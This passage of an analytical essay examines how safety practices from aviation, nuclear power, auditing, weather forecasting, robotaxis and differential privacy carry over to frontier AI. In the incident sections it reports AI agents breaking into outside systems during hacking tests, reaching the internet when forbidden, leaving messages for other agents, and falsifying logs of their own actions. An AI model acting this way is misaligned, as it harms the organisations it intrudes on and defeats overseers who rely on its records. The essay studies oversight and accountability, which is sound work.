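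A frontier model has no part like the pump, whose failure rate is known. Aviation engineers don't assign failure rates to ordinary software either. They grade it by how bad its failure would be, and require more rigorous development and checking for the most severe grades. An AI developer who claimed that a model would fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours would therefore be making a kind of claim that aviation engineers don't make even about software they can read.

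### What failure-free testing can prove

Without a fault tree, a developer can still run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose it runs *n* times without one. If the true chance of failure on each run is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

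After 3,000 runs without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. If one failure occurs during testing, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that this makes it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. They argued that engineers also can't establish such low failure rates with any confidence by extrapolating from how quickly failures decline as bugs are fixed. Combining several versions of the program wouldn't avoid the problem, because engineers would need to show that the versions fail independently, which takes just as much testing.

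Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record should lead someone to believe. If a person starts out knowing almost nothing about a system, and it then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *x* hours is about

*t* / (*t* + *x*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only about even. Justifying much more confidence requires strong evidence from before the test, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, and such evidence is scarce for neural networks.

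AI developers do have one way to speed this up, because they can run many copies of a model at the same time. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. The calculation would then be sound if four things were true:

- The test tasks resemble real use, including attacks and unusual requests.
- The runs are independent, so that a million similar tasks don't count as a million separate tests.
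- Somebody notices every failure. A crash is obvious, but a subtle lie or a hidden flaw in a program may not be.
- The system stays the same, with no retraining.

Frontier models do badly on all four, and they may also recognise that they are being tested. More computing power alone won't solve any of these problems.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation in which OpenAI ran the model on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as an earlier model. If some kind of misbehaviour never appeared in those 54,000 tasks, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be one in 18,000, so a model that did a million tasks a day could still misbehave that way about 55 times a day. That limit applies only to tasks like the ones in the simulation. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues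 strongly against drawing broad conclusions about alignment from numbers on mundane tasks, and the statistics support that objection.

More modest claims are practical to test. To show that a model gives dangerous medical advice less than once in 1,000 ordinary questions, a developer needs 3,000 good questions and someone qualified to mark the answers. Robotaxi companies can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers because ordinary crashes are common enough to count.

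### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. A *compute threshold* depends on how much computation went into a model, which is a crude guide to how dangerous the model is. A *capability threshold* depends on what the model can do. A *risk threshold* depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. This is what people care about, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate.

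Several groups have tried to estimate the risk from AI anyway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to trace the paths from a model's features to harm in society, place each path in a band of likelihood and severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much damage they do.

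These models look like fault trees, but a nuclear engineer filling in a fault tree can look up how often a type of pump has failed. The cyber researchers instead asked human experts, and language models playing experts, what AI systems' scores on hacking exercises implied about real attacks. They then ran simulations that carried the uncertainty in those estimates through to the result. The simulations can show how much that uncertainty matters, but they can't correct a mistake that all the experts share or add a kind of attack that nobody thought of.

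The uncertainty also grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the final answer could typically be off by a factor of about 12 in either direction. If the experts were too optimistic by that much about every step, it would be off by a factor of 243. Raman and colleagues similarly warn that estimates for rare or new catastrophes tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

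Numerical thresholds can be hard to define even when they describe a model's abilities rather than its risk. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. The company clarified this threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July, after people asked about cases where AI sped up research while something else slowed it down. Anthropic decided that such cases would not count, and admitted that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

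### Useful guesses or false precision

Defenders of rough estimates can point to the first full risk assessment of nuclear power, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US government and published in 1975. Regulators had mostly worried about a large pipe suddenly breaking, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted. The team had identified the kinds of failure to look for, whether or not its estimate of the overall probability was right.

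A review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis had already criticized that overall probability in 1978. It concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and it couldn't say whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. But the panel praised the method and wanted regulators to use it more. It seems right to treat risk estimates for AI the same way. If an assessment suggests that most of the danger comes from stolen models, a company can spend more on security without trusting the overall probability.

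Critics worry that people will believe a numerical risk estimate even when it is only a guess. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers said it was closer to one in 100. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked where the managers' confidence came from. The program eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' number was worse than no number, because it made a guess look like the result of engineering analysis. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue more broadly that AI companies' thresholds are weaker than those established in other safety-critical fields.

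Defenders reply that releasing a model implies a judgement about its risk, whether or not anyone writes it down, and that others can challenge a written estimate. This is convincing as long as the estimate includes its range of uncertainty. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and a developer's best estimate is one in 50,000 but could be wrong by a factor of 12. The true figure could then be as high as one in about 4,200, so the developer hasn't shown that it meets the limit. It would need a best estimate of one in 120,000 to be reasonably sure of meeting it. Raman and colleagues recommend safety margins for this reason, and would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds now than wait for better data.

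Someone also has to choose the risk limit. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that in the older industries government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing it against the benefits. AI developers mostly decide for themselves. A developer can use better statistics to estimate risk more accurately, but not to decide how much danger other people should have to accept.

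## Do red teams, audits and incident reports keep their force in AI?

As long as AI developers set their own limits, outsiders need a way to check whether developers stay within them. Older industries use red teams to look for weaknesses, audits to check companies' claims, and incident reports to learn from failures. These practices depend less on how a neural network works than on who is allowed to investigate and who must act on the findings. A company or a legislature could therefore create many of the conditions these practices need but lack in AI, without a scientific breakthrough.

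### From war games to computer security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teams to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. American simulations in the Cold War used red for the Soviet Union. Planners had to face an opponent who was trying to beat them, which made the flaws in a plan harder to overlook.

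In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending independent teams to play attackers against classified computer systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes the practices that computer security has since developed around such teams. The team and its client agree on *rules of engagement*, which set out what the team may attack and how. The team imitates a realistic attacker so that it looks for the weaknesses that matter most. Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, people who find a flaw tell those who can fix it before they tell everyone else.

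A red team reduces harm only if somebody fixes what it finds. In ordinary software, a small code change is often enough to fix a problem. Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations also track the findings, decide which are urgent, and check that the fixes don't cause new problems.

### What happened to the findings

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises on AI models and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it, or what to report. Some teams had a definite target, such as risks to national security, while others were just looking for "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the exercises with experts ran for six or seven months. People who were short of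 time sometimes kept returning to subjects on which the model misbehaved easily, which could leave harder subjects untested.

All six exercises found problems, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led a company to hold back its model. One reason, Feffer and colleagues suggest, is that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, while outside teams that would recommend it often have no power to make it happen. The researchers also often couldn't tell whether the company had dealt with the problems. They concluded that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater". That is a fair judgement of the public record, though they acknowledge that companies may have done more in private.

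Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by January 2025, but *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) still acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well such work succeeds. Later that year, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) described a field that lacked a coherent theory and in which few people had tried large public exercises run by outsiders. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer red teams. None of the AI papers reported the stage before an exercise begins, when a computer red team would agree on its rules, and none of the computer papers reported a team attacking an AI component. Papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do, but the two groups clearly had little contact.

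Sinha and colleagues want AI flaws and other software flaws to be handled together, because an AI product is a model surrounded by ordinary software and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest. Opponents prefer separate disclosure centres and reward schemes for AI flaws, because they fear that the structure used in computer security would be wrong for a field that is changing fast. Sinha and Grimes work at the Software Engineering Institute, which has coordinated reports of software flaws for decades. They therefore have a stake in which system is adopted, but their argument is still convincing for AI products.

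Red teaming carries over less well to the model itself, because many well-known flaws in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that computer security has such flaws too, including Spectre, a weakness in modern processors. Engineers block the Spectre attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out, and add further layers of protection. This approach is sensible, but each finding is less useful than in ordinary software, because retraining a model may remove only the examples that the red team found.

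Some findings do now lead to changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Bad results can even stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, although those results came from alignment tests and not, as far as OpenAI has said, from a red team.

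### What eight industries told Microsoft

In December 2024 Microsoft began asking independent experts how eight other fields test for risk, and its *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* summarises their case studies. In civil aviation, nuclear energy, medical devices and drugs, a product has to pass strict tests before anyone may use it. These testing systems give strong assurance but can be slow and expensive, and many grew out of well-documented failures. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, the system's surroundings keep changing, so testers may be trying mainly to learn about risks, and a bad result doesn't necessarily trigger enforcement.

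Alp's *Testing in Aircraft Design and Manufacturing*, the aviation case study, describes a strict kind of testing. Manufacturers test partly to improve a design, but they also have to show an authority that the aircraft meets regulations, because it can't legally fly without approval. A written requirement defines a pass, and the authority acts on the result. Most AI red teams have no written requirement to test against and nobody outside the company who acts on what they find.

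Microsoft concludes that reliable testing needs a careful definition of what the test measures and why, common standards for running it, and users who understand what the result means for their decision. AI red teaming falls well short on the definition and the standards. Experts warned that early choices about a testing system are hard to undo. In drug regulation, they saw a possible trade-off between testing before sale and watching for problems afterwards.

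The experts on genome editing and nanoscience said it was hard to set risk limits before anyone knew what the technology would be used for. Microsoft takes this as support for flexible rules that depend on the use. Bloomfield and Rushby reached a similar view from engineering, so the view has some merit. But Microsoft sells AI, commissioned the studies and wrote the summary, and flexible rules would probably suit it. Rules that apply only to particular uses would also miss harm that a model does before its release, such as the harm done in 2026.

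### Why people trust auditors, and when they shouldn't

Investors can rely on auditors they have never met because accounting standards define what a company must disclose, auditors see the company's private records, and other rules limit auditors' financial ties to their clients. Investors can also sue over a negligent audit, and a regulator can bar the firm that did it.

Even so, auditors have missed enormous frauds. Brundage and colleagues cite the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Later reforms did not eliminate these conflicts of interest. Auditors can also follow every procedure and still miss the larger problem, and the public tends to think that an audit rules out fraud, which is more than auditors promise. Similarly, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the aviation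 regulator had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information check frontier AI companies' safety claims and judge their practices against standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best anyone had achieved by the end of 2025, and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second level, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more, rely less on the company's word, and assess the company's risks as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the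 company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

Labelling audits this way should help avoid the false expectations that surround financial audits, because readers would know how much the auditor had taken on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, and they want a separate body to supervise the auditors. The paper discusses conflicts of interest at length, but several of its many co-authors have one themselves, because they work for organisations that assess or insure AI and would gain from a demand for audits.

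Auditors also need standards to audit against, and those for frontier AI are still immature. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that even voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States. It cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court might similarly decide that a reasonable AI developer would have followed a published standard, whether or not its competitors did. That could put real pressure on companies, but only after someone has suffered harm and sued, and a vague standard would give the court little basis for judging the developer's conduct.

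### Six days at OpenAI

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in late 2025 had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer did. They worked under private contracts and produced one-off assessments, which soon went out of date as companies updated their systems.

A few evaluators now get much more access. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study how its models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand transcripts that included the models' private reasoning. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to provide fuller data after they reported that their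 evidence was incomplete.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own systems, its handling of the affair, and its planned fixes. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR was allowed to describe these terms, and it says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

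According to Fortune (2026), METR's report on the incident was 91 pages long and OpenAI's, published the same day, was 37. The outside investigators at METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their agreed scope, so the public received OpenAI's account alongside METR's without METR having verified it.

METR took no fee, which avoids the most obvious of the problems at Enron. But it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Three people couldn't read that much text, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says were often unreliable. If those agents ran on OpenAI's models, as the free credits suggest, the investigators were relying partly on OpenAI's own products to judge its products.

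METR also depends on AI companies' goodwill. To its credit, it discloses in a footnote that its work requires good relationships with them and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators again. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A listed company must hire an auditor even if the last one upset it, but no AI company was required to give METR access.

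### What the law requires companies to report

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases, mostly from news reports, in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Brundage and colleagues compared its 300 most recent entries with the four categories of risk that they want auditors to cover. Every entry fitted the categories, apart from minor incidents and those involving other kinds of AI, such as driverless cars. This is reassuring about the categories, but news reports can't show what companies haven't disclosed.

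The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers three break-ins by Anthropic's models. The entry's AI-generated summary attributes them to misconfigured test environments, which is also Anthropic's explanation. People can learn from such an entry that an incident happened, but nobody has investigated the cause on their behalf.

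The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

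Three of the four kinds of incident in California's law involve actual injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. This counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, but for hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could probably argue about whether the incident qualified. People in aviation, by contrast, are asked to report surprising events even if nobody was hurt.

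Companies file these reports confidentially. California will publish anonymous summaries from 2027, but for now outsiders can't tell how many reports companies have filed, or whether anyone has learned from them. OpenAI did not report the May 2026 incident under the EU's rules, which suggests that at least some events are missing from the reports.

### How one disclosure led to another

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had played a part in the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed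 the break-in.

Anthropic looked for similar events after OpenAI's announcement, much as airlines check their own planes after a report of a defective orange wire. This is some of the best evidence that incident reports can work for AI. But Anthropic chose to look, and OpenAI's announcement did not oblige other developers to do the same. Outside testers can also find such events. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that a British safety evaluation had caught agents built on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

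OpenAI might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face if an earlier warning had reached the right people. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in late May one of the company's teams noticed forbidden internet access and an agent leaving messages for other agents. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two events only on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. Macrae described a similar weakness in hospital incident reporting.

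Anthropic's incidents also show that AI developers could have learned from computer red teams to define which systems are in scope before starting. A computer red team does this in its rules of engagement. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where the models could search, and wrongly told them that they had no internet access. Anthropic thinks the models would probably never have gone online if the instructions had said clearly which systems were in scope.

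### Does AI have an accident investigator?

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes and enforces the rules, and it looks for causes without assigning legal blame. No equivalent body investigated the AI incidents of 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee its review, and the company chose the outside advisers.

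The European Commission has come closest of any public body. Euronews reported in October on its interest in the two companies, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers what happened, since some think its research exemption applies to such tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

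| | US air accident investigators | METR at OpenAI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | The Board, under a legal duty | OpenAI | The Commission |
| Who sets the scope | The Board | OpenAI | The Commission |
| Can they demand evidence? | Yes | No | Yes, where the AI Act applies |
| Who controls what they publish | The Board | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | The Commission |
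| Main purpose | To find causes and prevent the next accident | To understand how the models behaved | To enforce the law |

METR has the same purpose as aviation investigators but none of their powers. The Commission does have such powers, but it uses them for a different purpose, and a company facing a large fine has good reason to say as little as it can. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", which resembles aviation's approach, except that in aviation the people who set blame aside don't work for the airline. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

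Investigators of AI incidents would have some advantages over those in other fields. They could read the model's reasoning, where the company had kept it, and rerun the same model under the same conditions. But they couldn't simply trust the records. METR found that agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Developers would need to start keeping logs that their models can't alter before the next incident happens.

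## Which borrowed practices have worked on learned systems?

Weather forecasters can check their predictions against the actual weather almost every day. They were judging computer models this way long before anyone trained a neural network on weather, and the method works on neural networks too. A few other borrowed practices have also worked on learned systems, though each supports a much smaller claim than "this AI is safe".

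### Scoring hurricane forecasts

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare the forecasts with the best reconstruction of what each storm did. Under the rules in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), they score the original forecast even if a special advisory later replaced it, and they compare models only on cases that every model forecast.

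An average error in miles can mislead, because some storms are easier to predict than others. The Center therefore also calculates *skill*:

skill (%) = 100 × (*b* − *f*) / *b*

Here *f* is the forecast's error and *b* is the error of a simple baseline, which predicts from the tracks of past storms and this storm's current motion, without data on the current atmosphere. A forecast as accurate as the baseline has a skill of zero, and a less accurate one has negative skill.

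Nothing in the formula depends on how anyone produced the forecast. Conventional models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, while Google DeepMind's model learned from past weather and nearly 5,000 past storms. The Center first used AI models in its operations in 2025. These were the average errors in predicting where Atlantic storms would go that year, in nautical miles:

| | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
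|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
| Main US physics-based global model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| The Center's official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind's model | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |

DeepMind's model had a skill of 78% for forecasts two days ahead, and the Center's forecasters had 74%. The forecasters were slightly better at five days, but that comparison includes only 59 forecasts.

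The model has done even better in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September its track forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific beat the Center's by as much as 30% at five days, and its forecasts of storm strength were roughly as good. Little of that evidence came from the Atlantic, where NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms, including one hurricane. In August, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced a paper in *Nature* showing that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

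Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail, but DeepMind's model does it with data about 100 times coarser than traditional models use. Nobody fully understands why this works, and the company calls it an open research question. Forecasters can still rely on the model's scores, because the scores don't depend on knowing why it works.

The same scoring also exposes bad learned models. The European weather centre's (ECMWF's) AI model was good at predicting where storms would go, but Lowry reports that it predicted their strength less accurately than a forecast from simple climate averages. The centre then trained a second system to predict the first one's mistakes. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that the corrected model matched leading systems on 2025 storms that had not been used to train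 the correction. By Lowry's account, the error fell by a factor of three. But the correction doesn't yet cover the sets of forecasts that professionals mostly use.

Public scores also let outsiders check official claims. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the Center's forecast is the most skilful, "surpassing any individual model forecast". That fits the Center's three-year comparison, which leaves out DeepMind's model, but not the Center's 2025 track results. Anyone can check this because the National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes its individual forecast errors back to 1970. These records matter more because several people who score the forecasts, including Cangialosi and Martinez, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper.

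A model can score well and still miss many storms or produce erratic forecasts. In the review file for *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), an anonymous referee objected that the paper scored only storms that every model had predicted. A model that missed many storms could look excellent on the few it did predict, so the referee asked for each model's hit rate. The Center also cares about steadiness, which average error doesn't measure, because officials can't keep reversing an evacuation. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in September were the most accurate but at first jumped around erratically.

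Forecasters therefore use the AI as one source among several. Hogsett says it makes different kinds of errors from physics-based models, so the two are useful together, much as voting among programs helps when their mistakes differ. The Center tested the AI models before relying on them, and it keeps people in charge of warnings.

Forecasting has conditions that most uses of AI lack. The outcome is known within days, and neither the model nor an opponent can change it. Forecasters also score the same predictions they relied on, so there is no gap between testing and use. The same referee noted that live forecasts are significantly harder than standard machine-learning evaluations, and had independently found that the model still did well on them. By these scores, the forecasts are better. DeepMind says its model helped the Center warn Jamaica about Hurricane Melissa in 2025, but nobody has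 measured how many lives the improvement saved.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo's robotaxis operate under several practices from older industries. Each car works within a limited operating domain, and Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version of its system is ready for the road. In a new city, it usually tests with a person behind the wheel before carrying the public without one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires operators to report crashes, including many that human drivers would never report to the police.

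By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 183 crashes causing any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers, and 93% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injury compared with an expected 169.

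The comparison depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo chooses. Drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as drivers in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes to the human figures. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so its result for them is probably slightly conservative.

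Waymo does this analysis itself, although it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re accounts for the old cars by comparing Waymo with people driving recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, almost the same reduction as against drivers in general. We still can't tell from these results how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

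Deaths are too rare to settle the matter. By the 3/*n* rule, even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the death rate for all American driving. The record also includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died.

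Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, failed despite having much of the same arrangement, including a limited operating area, state permits and a duty to report crashes. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, but the designers had not allowed for a person underneath the car.

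Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Crash reporting worked here only because officials had other evidence and the power to take the cars off the road.

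Waymo has had failures too. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart because both mispredicted how it would move while a tow truck pulled it at an odd angle. This is a common-mode failure, since every car runs the same software. Waymo recalled its software over that problem, and again in 2025 after cars hit gates and chains. In December 2025 it announced another recall because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases, some of them after Waymo thought it had fixed the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board then opened an investigation. Robotaxis therefore have an independent investigator, which frontier models lack.

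The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. It is much weaker evidence for any one borrowed practice, because nobody has run the same cars without a safety case. Some of the benefit presumably comes from having a driver that never gets drunk or looks at a phone. But the limited operating domain and the reporting rules make it possible for researchers to compare the cars with people driving in the same places.

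### Differential privacy

Neural networks sometimes memorise their training data, so a model trained on private emails might repeat one to a stranger. Statisticians faced a similar problem when they wanted to publish facts about a population without exposing anyone in it.

One of their solutions grew out of a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In a common version, a person asked an embarrassing question flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes will say yes three-quarters of the time, and someone whose true answer is no will say yes a quarter of the time. A single yes is weak evidence about the person who gave it, but researchers can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If 40% of people say yes, that share is about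 30%.

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and colleagues developed this idea into a definition, *differential privacy*. In the version that AI developers use, *M* is a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a network. *D* and *D′* are any two sets of data that differ in one record, and *S* is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

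Adding or removing one record can hardly change the probability of any result. ε (epsilon) limits how much the probability can change, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. In the coin survey, the probabilities differ by a factor of three, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise their confidence to at most 88% if ε is 2. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee is nearly worthless.

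Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google showed in 2016 how to train neural networks this way in practice. In ordinary training, one unusual example can have a large influence on the weights. Their method changes each step:

1. Calculate separately how each example would change the weights.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
3. Add the changes together, then add random noise in proportion to that fixed size.
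4. Update the weights, and add this step's loss of privacy to a running total.

No example can move the weights by more than a set limit, so the added noise hides whether the example was in the training data. The proof depends only on the limit, the amount of noise, how the procedure samples examples, and the number of steps, so it holds whatever the network learns. A further theorem shows that nobody can weaken the guarantee by analysing the finished model unless they bring in more information about the private data.

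Differential privacy avoids most of the difficulties that learned systems cause for other practices. Its guarantee rests on a mathematical proof about the training process, so developers don't need to test every possible question, and the guarantee holds even if the model behaves differently during tests. Developers can also calculate how much retraining could weaken the guarantee. Two training runs on the same data, each with an ε (the limit on privacy loss) of 2, have a combined ε of at most 4.

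The noise makes the model worse because it also obscures useful patterns. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, which it trained from the start with an ε of at most 2. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but said the model was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

The guarantee also covers less than the word "privacy" suggests. VaultGemma protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. Someone whose address appears in ten sequences gets a combined ε of up to 20, which permits a change in probability by a factor of hundreds of millions. Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. If a model learns that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can apply that to a smoker whose records were never in the data. Differential privacy also doesn't cover what users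 type into the finished model or prevent the model from giving dangerous advice.

Programmers also have to implement the method correctly. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested a published implementation by trying to tell whether a particular example had been in the training data. They succeeded often enough to conclude, with near certainty, that the code did not provide the guarantee claimed for it. Testing could expose the mistake, but no amount of testing could have proved that the guarantee held.

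### Randomised trials

Developers worry that AI could help people with little training do dangerous work in biology. Models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Researchers can measure how much AI helps, which they call *uplift*, by running a randomised trial, as they would for a drug. They can do this without understanding how the model works.

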